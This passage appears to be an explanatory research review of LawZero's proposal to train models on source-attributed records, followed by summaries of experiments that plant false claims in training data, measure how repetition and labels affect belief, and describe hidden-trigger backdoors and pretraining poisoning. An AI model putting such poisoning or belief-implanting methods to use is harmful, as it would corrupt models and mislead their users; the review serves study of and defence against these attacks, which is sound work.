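Whether attribution protects against repetition depends on how the system combines reports, and a worked example with invented numbers shows how much can go wrong. In terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, Bayes' rule is

odds after the reports = odds before × Pr(reports | true) / Pr(reports | false)

In this example, the probability that the Earth is flat starts at one in a million. Twenty people say that it is flat, and each is twice as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, each one doubles the odds, so all twenty multiply the odds by 1,048,576 and raise the probability to about 51%. Ten more such reports would raise it to 99.9%.

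Every report in this calculation has a named source, and every record is accurate. The system has separated claimants from claims, but it still calculates that the Earth is probably flat because it wrongly assumes that the reports are independent.

Now suppose there is a one-half chance that a group exists which would produce all the reports whether or not the claim is true. Call that chance g, and assume it doesn't depend on the planet's shape. If there is no such group, each person makes the report with probability a if the claim is true and b if it is false. For n reports, the odds are multiplied by

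( g + (1 − g)·aⁿ ) / ( g + (1 − g)·bⁿ )

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1 and the denominator is at least g, so the fraction is at most 1/g. When g is one half, the reports can at most double the odds, however many there are, so the probability that the Earth is flat stays at or below about two in a million.

The next table uses the values most favourable to the flat-Earth claim, a = 1 and b = 1/2, so that without a group everybody would report the claim if it were true.

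| Chance that such a group exists | Probability after 20 reports | Probability after 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent reports) | 51% | nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 34% | 50% |
| One in a hundred | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One half | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |

If there is even a remote possibility that the reports share an origin, repetition can raise the probability the system assigns to the claim only up to a limit. The reports are still evidence that the group exists. If the system started with a one-half chance that it does, twenty reports make its existence almost certain. This matches Bengio's explanation in his interview with Wiblin.

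Only evidence that the group could not have produced can raise the odds above the limit. A measurement from an instrument that no flat-Earther controls would multiply the odds by its full likelihood ratio, whether it supported a flat Earth or a round one.

Attribution helps a system recognise that twenty records naming the same society are connected, which it couldn't tell from twenty copies of the sentence alone. But names, venues and dates don't reveal every connection. Twenty websites with different authors could all have copied one pamphlet, and their records would look like independent testimony. The source-attributed dataset therefore also needs a model of shared causes, including copying, common teachers, group loyalty and paid campaigns.

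In the ideal version of LawZero's design, this happens automatically because the exact posterior takes into account every causal model with nonzero prior probability, including those in which one group produced all the posts. A real system would rely on the Explainer to propose that one group was responsible, but the Explainer is only required to consider whether each claim is true. If it proposed nothing else, the Predictor could make the error in the first row of the table.

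Bengio and colleagues assume that facts about the world will dominate the explanations, partly because a single fact can explain statements by many people in many places. The same reasoning could favour a popular falsehood, since "the Earth is flat" would also explain thousands of posts. Their better argument is that facts constrain one another. Two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said can both be true, but the Earth can't be both flat and round. Accepting that the Earth is flat therefore makes other records harder to explain. It is also a fact about the world that a community believes the Earth is flat, and this explains the same posts without creating that difficulty.

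### Objections and replies

Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly everything people write is a communication act, so a model may rarely see factual syntax in history or politics and may not learn to use it there. Bengio and colleagues reply that the compulsory latent variable gives the model practice with factual syntax on every claim in the dataset, whatever the subject. The dataset will also contain observations from medical studies, replicated measurements and formal proofs. And because people build sentences from familiar parts, a model should understand a factual statement even if it has seen statements of that type only as somebody's claims.

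Training doesn't guarantee that a latent variable will take on the meaning its name suggests. No record confirms or refutes most of these variables, so the one named "the Earth is flat" could come to stand for something like "people say that the Earth is flat", which would predict flat-Earth posts very well. When somebody at his talk asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning and conceded that he could not completely rule it out. The defence is that the same variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions all at once. Contradictions are especially useful, because people say both that the Earth is flat and that it is round. The defence looks weakest for a misconception that hardly anybody disputes in writing, because "true" and "widely said" would then fit the records about equally well.

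Somebody also has to decide what counts as verified. The stated rule allows only measurements, program outputs and proofs, but the examples are looser. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Both are true, but scientists inferred them from many observations rather than directly measuring or proving them. LawZero also gives the example that the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9 °F. Somebody measured that, but a dataset would normally get the figure from an agency's report, which is itself a communication act.

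In the talk, Bengio said to be very careful and to use factual syntax only for data known to be true. He classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. That is the safer reading of the rule, and it would make the smoking example a communication act too. The choice matters because a system that conditions on a statement as an observed fact gives it a probability of 1, which no later evidence can reduce. Around 1980, before researchers showed that a bacterium is a main cause of stomach ulcers, many doctors would have said that stress and acid cause most of them. If a pipeline of that time had labeled the doctors' view as verified, the system could not have unlearned it unless somebody corrected the dataset.

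Sorting mistakes can create the same problem by accident. Filing a real measurement as somebody's claim loses a little evidence, but filing a false claim as a fact makes the system treat a falsehood as certain, so it makes sense to file records as communication acts by default. Still, rare errors add up in such a large corpus. A billion records with one wrongly verified claim in every hundred thousand would contain 10,000 false "facts". Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors may occur, and recommend checks that flag suspicious observations and more abstention where safety is at stake. A useful check would have to estimate how probable a record is given all the others, because the system treats a record as certain once it has accepted it.

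A questioner at the talk pointed out that an adversary who knows about the pipeline could plant text to exploit it. Bengio said that developers must secure data collection against forged attributions, so that text recorded as coming from a web page really did come from that page. He added that current models confuse data with instructions, and that with a separate syntax, a model would treat a planted command only as something somebody wrote. The 2026 paper similarly treats a planted falsehood as evidence only that some source produced it, and the claim then has to compete with other explanations.

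Source attribution protects against some attacks better than others. A thousand fake websites that each call the Earth flat yield a thousand accurate records of who made the claim. If a system gives even a one-in-a-thousand chance to a coordinated campaign, these records can multiply its odds that the Earth is flat by at most a thousand. A forged page mistaken for a space agency's is worse, because the record of who spoke is false and the design assumes that every record is true. Bengio and colleagues say that their approach does not rule out attacks that systematically distort the training data or target the conversion process.

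If the dataset records the claims in scientific papers only as communication acts, the scientific consensus enters it in the same form as the Flat Earth Society's FAQ. LawZero intends this, as Bengio and colleagues want the system to treat accepted theories as useful hypotheses and weigh them against directly observed evidence, without having to accept today's consensus as true. The system can use authors, venues and dates to give more weight to reliable sources.

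The limit on how much repetition can support a claim then applies to scientists too, so a thousand textbooks that copied one another provide little more evidence than one. The claim that the Earth is round remains well supported, because surveyors, pilots, satellites and eclipses provide evidence that no single group could have produced. Many ordinary facts have much less support. A system can learn which sources are reliable by comparing their claims with verified facts, but these are scarce in fields such as local history. In those fields it should often answer with an intermediate probability, which would be honest but less useful than a direct answer from a good encyclopedia.

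Converting "torture is wrong" into a record that someone said it avoids the philosophical dispute over whether moral claims are true or false, because everybody agrees that the person either said it or didn't. This addresses a possible objection that the conversion takes sides, but the dispute returns when a user asks whether torture is wrong. Bengio and colleagues do not promise convergence on moral truth, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value.

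### What LawZero has yet to supply

The 2026 paper gives requirements for the conversion but no finished algorithm. A working algorithm would have to find each claim in a corpus the size of the web, identify who made it, and handle quotation, irony, fiction and anonymous posts. Layered reports are especially difficult. If a blogger writes that a newspaper said that a pilot saw no curvature, the pipeline can establish only that the blogger wrote this, and must infer whether the newspaper and the pilot made the statements attributed to them.

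The paper also leaves out adversarially selected data. Bengio and colleagues think that steering the posterior toward a particular effect through the choice of records would be hard to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident. The exclusion is a large one for a system trained on the open web, since people already publish text to influence what search engines and language models repeat.

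Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument applies in the limit of enough data and computing power. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over statements in natural language, so any real Predictor will only approximate it, and the paper leaves measuring that error to future work. Even the exact posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. The argument also assumes that facts about the world will dominate the explanations of what people say, and that a statement in factual syntax will keep its ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues say both assumptions need empirical testing.

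They report no experiment on either assumption. LawZero's list of its research includes a study of whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, but it includes no model trained on contextualized data. The list omits the 2026 paper, so it is only weak evidence that no such experiment exists.

Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to test the assumptions. Researchers could ask a trained system about the same claim in both formats and check that the answers differ where they should and stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They could also inspect the Explainer's suggestions to see whether it proposes facts about the world. Another option is to fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective, which would take less compute than training from scratch, as the full design does. But if the fine-tuned model failed, the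 result would be hard to interpret, because the model would already have learned from an enormous amount of unattributed text.

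## Experiments that vary how often a false claim appears in training

Adding copies of a false claim to a model's training text makes the model more likely to state it. The effect is clearest between about 100 and 1,000 copies per claim, where small models go from rarely giving the false answer to nearly always giving it. Beyond that, answers to direct questions have little room to change, but extra copies keep increasing the claim's influence on other tasks. The outcome also depends on how many true statements compete with the claim, how the claim is worded and how researchers test the model.

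Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most of these experiments use continued pretraining, in which a pretrained model is trained on more raw text. Developers also update models this way, and the new text may contain errors.

### Swapping true passages for false ones

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible falsehood. In the false versions, the tiger is the fastest animal instead of the cheetah, and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. Both versions appeared in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news stories and forum posts.

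The training text contained nothing else, and the researchers varied the share of passages that gave the false version. Each run lasted 12,000 steps of four passages each, or about 900 passages per fact if the passages were split evenly among the facts. The middle column of the table depends on that assumption.

| Share of passages that are false | False passages per fact (estimate) | Answers that were false |
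|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 5–9% |
| 50% | 460 | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | 830–920 | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for false shares from 50% to 100%, but its results section supports that figure only for the two highest shares. Typically between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither version, whatever the mixture, so false answers mostly replaced true ones as the false share rose.

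Churina and colleagues also measured belief in copies of the models saved during training, using log p(true answer) − log p(false answer), which is negative when a model prefers the falsehood. The proportion of facts on which a model preferred the falsehood stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped. When every passage was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, by which time the model had read roughly 80 false passages per fact. Over a whole run with the 10% mixture, a model read about 90 false passages and 830 true ones per fact, and it gave the false answer at most 9% of the time. This rough comparison suggests that a similar number of false passages can have very different effects depending on how many true ones accompany them.

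The false answers appeared in more than one form of question. After training, a model called the puck a ball both when asked directly and in a true-or-false format. The models also gave fewer correct answers in Russian, although they were more likely than in English to give an unclear answer instead of the false one. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply, while scores on TruthfulQA and a test of alignment with human preferences changed little in most runs. The 7-billion-parameter model improved at formal logic, an odd result that is a reason for caution about all the task scores.

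Long training on such a narrow corpus also damaged the models. When asked to justify a false answer, copies saved early in training gave coherent reasons, such as that helium has four protons. Copies saved after more than 1,000 steps still gave the false answer, but their justifications were often repeated text and sentence fragments. Some of the later errors on other tasks may come from this general decline.

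### The illusory truth effect

Churina and colleagues compare their results to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people tend to judge a false statement as more true after seeing it repeatedly, even when they know the correct answer. Someone who knows that the cheetah is the fastest animal may still find "the tiger is the fastest animal" more plausible after reading it several times. The researchers drew many of their facts from a set of general-knowledge questions, following Fazio and colleagues' 2015 study of the effect in people.

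They offer the analogy as motivation and do not claim that models and people work alike. The outcomes are similar in that repetition can compete with existing knowledge. But the training loss rewards a model for reproducing the sentences in its training data, while people who read false statements in a psychology experiment are not rewarded for reproducing them.

### Adding false statements beside true ones

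In the *Layer of Truth* experiment, each extra false passage replaced a true one. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) instead kept the number of true statements fixed in one set of experiments in *Misinformation without Triggers*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on sentences about 43 countries and their capitals, with 465 true sentences per country. For 11 of the countries, they added as many as 1,000 false sentences each, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same corpus, with true sentences in place of the false ones.

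For this design, the prediction from the counting argument about pretraining loss is the false capital's share of the sentences about a country. With 465 true sentences and 100 false ones, that share is 18%. The table compares it with two measurements: the average preference for the false capital when a model's scores for the two capitals are scaled to add up to 100%, and the share of tests in which the false capital scored higher.

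| False sentences per country | False share of sentences about it | Average preference for the false capital | Tests the false capital won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 17% (0.5B model) | not given |
| 500 | 52% | 43% (1.5B model) | 55% (both models) |
| 1,000 | 68% | 61% (0.5B), 57% (1.5B) | 100% (both models) |

The preferences follow the false share fairly closely, falling a little below it when there are more false copies. The match is partly luck, because each score is an average over the tokens of a name rather than a plain probability. Even so, the preference rises gradually and the answer switches suddenly, as the counting argument predicts. At 1,000 copies, the model favors the false capital in every test, although its average preference for it is only about 60%.

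A test of written answers can miss the gradual rise. In a separate run, Tian and Rizoiu spread 999 false sentences over all the target countries. Neither model wrote a false capital in reply to any of 55 prompts. But both gave the false capital's first token a probability of about 13%, compared with less than 1% in the controls trained on true statements.

Far fewer copies can be enough when the training text contains no competing true sentences. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 128 false statements for each of 12 countries, with background text that never mentioned those countries. Both models then preferred the false capital for all 12. The researchers also used a learning rate at least four times higher than for the small Qwen models, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the lack of competing sentences.

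One of the small models that had learned false capitals kept producing them after the repetition stopped. After further training on text that left out the affected countries, it completed 146 of 165 prompts with a false capital, up from 121. Training on the true statements restored the correct answers.

### Why a false answer changes few decisions

In their main comparison, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models with 1,000 false statements per country. To test whether the models relied on these statements, they built a game called Guess the Capital, which does not appear in the training text. A board shows eight cities, and a program picks a country's capital using the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The program never changes, so any difference in its choices comes from the model's answers.

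The table gives averages over five training runs. Each arrow goes from the matched model trained on true statements to the model trained on false ones.

| Model | False answers to direct questions | Game choices of the false capital | Correct game choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9 → 21.3% | 56.5 → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6 → 5.6% | 88.7 → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8 → 4.9% | 91.4 → 87.6% |
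| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4 → 6.8% | 84.7 → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1 → 2.8% | 95.8 → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1 → 13.4% | 88.1 → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3 → 2.7% | 99.4 → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6 → 6.4% | 84.2 → 78.9% |

The models gave the false answer to direct questions in 95.8 to 100% of cases, but the false capital gained only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points in the game. Part of this gap comes from scoring, because a direct question counts as a failure even if the model prefers the false capital only slightly, as the small models did.

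Most of the gap appears when the question changes form. The smallest model favoured the false capital in 100% of direct comparisons and 94.5% of choices among eight named cities. On a single game question that put the true and false capitals on opposite sides, it favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% for truthfully trained models. The model had learned to complete a sentence about France with "Berlin", but that had much less effect on whether it placed France's capital in a group of cities that included Berlin.

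The program's rule then filters out isolated errors. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false one normally wins only if at least three of those four answers favor it. If the answers were independent, a 42.4% error rate would produce three or more such answers on about 21% of boards, close to the measured 21.3%. The truthful models' rate would do so on about 7%, close to the measured 6.9%. This calculation ignores ties and the other six cities, and it fits the 1.5-billion-parameter model less well, giving about 3% compared with a measured 5.6%.

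Another of their tests shows that a model can state a false fact without using it to answer a related question. The researchers asked for the currency used in a country's capital. One model that had learned that Berlin is the capital of Chile answered "Chilean peso" when it gave only the currency. When the prompt told it to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 such questions about currencies and continents, put to three models, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they answered directly. The false fact affected the answer mainly when the model wrote it down first. Repeated falsehoods could therefore be more harmful in models that reason step by step, although very few of these questions passed the researchers' strictest checks.

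The gap may be narrower for some kinds of training text. Tian and Rizoiu trained small models repeatedly on five sentence patterns. Slocum and colleagues used varied documents, and their models often relied on the false baking temperature in other tasks. Varied documents may make a claim affect more of a model's behavior, but none of the experiments covered here compares repeating one sentence with training on the same number of different documents.

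Direct questions can also make a model look safer than it is. At 500 false sentences per country, the two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 tests each, but the false sentences had moved their preferences a long way without quite reversing them. The countries that passed accounted for 26 of the 63 boards where the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 with the larger model. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about 3 and 1.5 boards.

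Adding more copies of the false claim kept affecting models' decisions after their answers to direct questions had stopped changing. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models chose the false capital than after matched truthful training. In all nine cells, models already gave the false answer to direct questions at least 98% of the time.

| Model | 128 copies | 1,000 copies | 4,000 copies |
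|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.0 | 10.3 | 17.2 |

The increase per copy gets smaller as the number of copies grows. For Gemma, going from 128 to 1,000 copies added 4.3 points, and the next 3,000 copies added 6.9. The Llama and Gemma figures for 128 copies come from single runs, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.

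Retraining models on the true fact restored their ability to state it more reliably than their ability to make decisions based on it. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, false statements had replaced all the true ones about the target countries. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but its game accuracy averaged 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight cards. A truthful model given the same extra training scored 88.4%. In another experiment, where the original text kept true statements alongside the false ones, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The true statements may have limited the damage, but the two experiments differed in other ways too, and corrected Llama and Gemma models lost the ability to make related decisions even when they had never seen the falsehoods.

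### When the wording matters more than the number

Real misinformation usually gets more than one fact wrong. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had reported various kinds of legal action against 183 people, including charges against 24 for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. The posts gave the wrong number and described charges as arrests for arson.

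Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They compared it with models trained on corrected posts or neutral text in place of those passages. Each group generated 36 answers to prompts about the fires, and most of the prompts did not mention arson. After training on the false posts, 15 answers claimed there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

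To separate the number from the wording, the researchers wrote passages in four versions, with 12 answers for each.

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charged | 0% | 0% |
| 183 people, charged | 0% | 42% |
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 people, arrested for arson | 67% | 42% |

Models learned the arson story from the false wording, even when it appeared beside the correct number, but not from the inflated number alone. Counting how often a corpus contains "183" would therefore be a poor way to predict a model's answers about the fires. The experiment has few answers and only one story, but the wording had this effect in all three training runs.

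In the bushfire study, a model trained on 25 false passages asserted arson arrests in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 in the matching run with 100 passages. The study therefore does not show that fewer passages do less harm. A single pair of runs can't establish a trend, but it suggests that a model can learn a false story from few passages when the training text contains few competing accounts.

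### Absolute count and share of the corpus

A thousand false documents would make up a much larger share of a small corpus than of a web-sized one. If the counting argument is right, a false claim's share of the statements that answer the same question should matter more than its count or its share of the whole corpus. The experiments with capitals fit that prediction. A full test would fix the number of false statements and enlarge the rest of the corpus, which no experiment described here does.

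In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, an early study that trained models from scratch, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) fixed the share of planted text at 0.1% of the corpus. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In one experiment, the planted text consisted of dialogues in which an assistant gave wrong answers to factual comparisons or always recommended one product over another. Post-training did not remove the bias, and one of the 7-billion-parameter models still answered that Texas is smaller than California.

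The 0.1% share amounts to 100 million tokens. If one model received all 100 comparisons in equal parts, each got about a million tokens, or roughly 10,000 short dialogues. That is well above the amounts at which direct answers saturated in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments. The result shows that false beliefs from pretraining can survive post-training, but not that a handful of documents would have been enough to instill them.

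Zhang and colleagues also report an effect at a share of 0.001%, but for a hidden trigger, not a false claim. The trigger is an unusual string of characters that makes the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contains it. Souly and colleagues (2025) later found that attacks with triggers need a nearly constant number of documents even as the corpus grows. A trigger is rare by design, so almost nothing else in the corpus contradicts the planted documents. A false claim about the shape of the Earth is contradicted by all the text that gives the right answer, and the amount of that text normally grows with the corpus. The nearly constant number therefore shouldn't hold for false claims about well-documented facts, though it might come closer to holding for a claim about a village bridge that almost nobody else has written about.

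Medical misinformation is a more realistic case. Alber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) compared models trained on planted medical falsehoods with unpoisoned models. Clinical reviewers judged the harm in passages without knowing which model had produced them. *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites the study as evidence that such poisoning attacks work on medical models. Reviewing whole passages usefully complements the tests of single facts, because a harmful passage need not repeat any planted sentence.

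Researchers can't tell how often a real-world falsehood appears in training data just by counting it on the web, because developers crawl only part of the web and filter what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the effect of this selection in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

The number of different falsehoods in training can matter as well as the number of copies of each. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned a model on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a marked statement of the fact. They then placed a new false fact in the same marked position. The original model answered 9% of the time as though the new fact were its own knowledge. That rose to 65% after training on 100 different facts and 86% after 10,000. The model had learned to accept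 whatever stood in that position, which repeating a single claim would not necessarily teach.

### Model size and prior knowledge

Larger models learned false answers about as readily as small ones. In *Layer of Truth*, the largest model had the highest rate of false answers, about 64%. At 1,000 copies, all three sizes of Qwen2.5 named the false capital at least 97% of the time when asked directly. Size made more difference to decisions, where false choices rose by 14.4 points in the smallest Qwen model and 3.1 in the largest. But they rose by 10.3 points in Gemma-2-9B, which is three times as large as the largest Qwen model, so the type of model and its earlier training matter too. Lin and colleagues found in 2021 that larger models repeated more misconceptions, but they studied falsehoods that the models had already picked up from ordinary text, so the results don't conflict.

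Better prior knowledge seems to have limited how far the falsehood spread without preventing the model from learning it. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model knew the capitals much better after truthful training than the 0.5-billion one did. With 500 false sentences per country, the two models failed the same share of direct tests, but in the game the false capital gained only 3.0 points with the larger model, compared with 11.6 with the smaller.

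Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, frequently mentioned facts than for specialised ones. The argument from coherence suggests the opposite. But their training text contained only passages about the 52 facts, so during continued pretraining the model read little text that a false belief, such as that cheetahs are slower than tigers, would have made harder to predict. The false alternatives also differed in plausibility. Mixing the false passages into ordinary web text would be a fairer test of the argument.

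### What is true and what sounds true

Training a model on more ordinary text, with no planted claims, does not push it steadily towards truth or towards popular error. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of two openly documented model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved throughout pretraining. They first showed a model examples that were obviously true or obviously false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they asked about true claims that sound false, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", and misconceptions that may sound right, such as "Frogs are reptiles".

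A model that had learned from the examples to tell true from false should do well on the new claims, while one that had learned to tell plausible from implausible should do badly. The models switched back and forth between the two patterns, often suddenly, even after trillions of training tokens, while their scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. In another test from the same study, where the right answer to a sum competed with an obvious number pattern, a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 81.7% within 40 billion tokens.

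Wen and colleagues suspect that patterns compete for limited capacity and that the text a model has read most recently helps determine which one it follows. They supported this by choosing training text that steadied a model's behaviour on the number-pattern test, but they did not repeat the experiment for true and plausible claims. They also did not count how often each misconception occurred in the corpus, so their results do not measure dose. The results do complicate Michaelov and Bergen's finding that the accuracy of older Pythia models on TruthfulQA declined during training. They also make it harder to measure dose by comparing two pretraining runs, because a difference between one saved copy from each run could come from one of these sudden switches rather than from the number of false documents.

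## Experiments that label false claims during fine-tuning

Labeling a training document as false does little to stop a model from learning the document's claims. A model fine-tuned on thousands of documents that make a false claim and carry such labels usually asserts the claim afterward, although it mostly rejects the claim when the same documents are in its prompt. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) named this effect in their paper *Negation Neglect*. It matters for LawZero's proposal because a record of who made a claim is also a label, and might have just as little effect on what a model learns.

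### An early sign

Slocum and colleagues came across the effect in 2025 while implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted the facts one at a time, fine-tuning the model on 40,000 artificial documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. To test whether the model would still learn from the documents if it could tell they were fake, they added warnings to them. One described the text as "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". Another called it "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and a longer one listed which parts were untrue.

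The warnings weakened the models' belief in blatant falsehoods, such as the inverse cube law of gravity. They made little or no difference to more plausible ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Yet when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the warnings and classified the text as false.

### Six invented claims

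Mayne and colleagues used much heavier warnings. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold at the 2024 Olympics, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python programming textbook, and that a man called Brennan Holloway works as a dentist. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 varied documents that treated it as true. Some of the Sheeran documents were Reddit arguments about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

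They then put several sentences of warning before and after each document. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reproduces one of these warnings, which includes the sentence "The scenario presented is wholly imaginary from beginning to end".

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim. The questions were of four types, including open-ended questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, and questions that tested whether the model had only learned to repeat the claim. The main experiment used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and its belief rates, averaged over the six claims, were as follows.

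| What the model was given | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in fine-tuning | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in fine-tuning | 92.4% |

Fine-tuning on documents without warnings raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points, and the warnings reduced that rise by only 3.8 points. Mayne and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so it isn't limited to small models.

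### Changing the wording of the denial

A warning at the top of a long document may be too far from the claim to affect how the model learns it. To test this, the researchers put warnings immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Belief rates were about as high as before, but two other changes lowered them.

| How the documents deny the claim | Illustration | Belief rate |
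|---|---|---|
| Warnings around every sentence that makes the claim | "The next sentence is false. Sheeran won the gold." | About as high as without warnings |
| Corrections that state the truth | "Noah Lyles won the gold, not Sheeran." | 39.9% |
| Denial inside the sentence | "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Corrections included the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, along with the false one. They helped least with the more plausible claims. For the last row, Mayne and colleagues generated new documents that described the claim as a myth throughout, so the documents differed in more than the position of the word "not".

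The 7% belief rate was for the claim that Holloway was a dentist. Holloway is an invented character, so the model had no other information about him. After training on thousands of statements that he was not a dentist, the model answered open-ended questions by saying that he wasn't one, but it still wrote "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence about him. The researchers suspected that it had learned to associate his name with the word. They repeated the experiment without training the model to predict words related to dentistry, and the belief rate fell to 1.6%.

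Suspicion of denials can't explain the results in the table. A denial can rationally make a claim more believable. For example, if a company suddenly announces that its cheese contains no glass, shoppers may start to wonder whether it does. But "the following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" deny the same thing, so a reader who treated denials as suspicious should react to both in much the same way.

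### Labels for fiction, low probability and unreliable sources

Mayne and colleagues also tested four labels that change how much a reader should trust a claim without simply denying it. These included labels that marked the document as fiction, gave the claim a low probability of being true (3%, for example), or attributed it to an unreliable source. The researchers placed the labels either around the whole document or around each sentence that mentioned the claim.

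Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's belief rate rose from 12.0% before training to above 97% afterwards, with every label and in both positions. Even with the 3% label, which marked the claim as very unlikely, the model answered as though the claim were almost certainly true.

The label that marks a source as unreliable is the closest to LawZero's proposal, because it concerns where a claim comes from. It gave the model enough information to discount the claim, but the model didn't use that information when answering questions later. However, the label was outside the sentence that made the claim, whereas a communication act puts the claimant and the claim in the same sentence, as in "the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward".

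### Reading a claim and learning it

The 15.3% and 88.6% figures come from two ways of giving a model the same text. A model that has a document in its prompt can refer back to the warning while it answers. After fine-tuning, the model answers without the document and has only the changes that training made to its weights.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that the attention heads (units of the attention mechanism) that support an answer when the prompt has no negation attend less to that answer's words when a negation is added. A model presumably processes a warning in a training document in a similar way. But training adjusts the weights to make the document's words more probable, and most of those words describe Sheeran's victory.

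Slocum and colleagues compared the two routes in more detail by measuring what they call depth of belief. They tested whether a model uses the false fact in related tasks, whether it sticks to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true statements. For the comparison with prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each fact and kept the most effective one.

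Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the false facts in tasks such as writing code for an oven, but they reacted differently when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept it, except for some of the blatant falsehoods, and often argued for it using details from the artificial documents. Giving a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B more time to reason made almost no difference.

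Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true from false statements using a model's activations. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, whether they came from a prompt or from fine-tuning. In a stricter test, the researchers trained new probes on implanted claims, both true and false, and tested them on other implanted claims. These probes identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers note that the probes may have detected a by-product of the model's training rather than disbelief.

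Sutradhar and Roger recorded whether models said where a false fact came from. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Models fine-tuned on documents about the fact instead presented it as their own knowledge. The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words that activity makes more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. In a model fine-tuned on that fact, they came up about as rarely as for true facts.

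Ordinary models can therefore keep a claim separate from its source when both are in the prompt, but they tend to lose that separation when fine-tuned on documents. So prompt experiments are a poor guide to whether a source-attributed dataset would work.

### Why the label has so little effect

A model could fit the documents with warnings by learning either that Sheeran won or that documents with these warnings describe a victory that never happened. Mayne and colleagues argue that models have an inductive bias towards the first, meaning that training tends to find that solution even though the second fits the data equally well.

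They tested this in two phases, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015:
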